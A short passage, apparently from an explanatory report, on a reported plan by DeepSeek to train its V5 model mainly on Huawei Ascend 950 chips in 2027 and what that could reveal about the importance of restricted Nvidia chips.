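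DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). If it does, a developer that has already trained competitive models on Nvidia chips will have to rely mainly on domestic ones, and V5's size, cost and timing may give a better idea of how much the restricted chips mattered.
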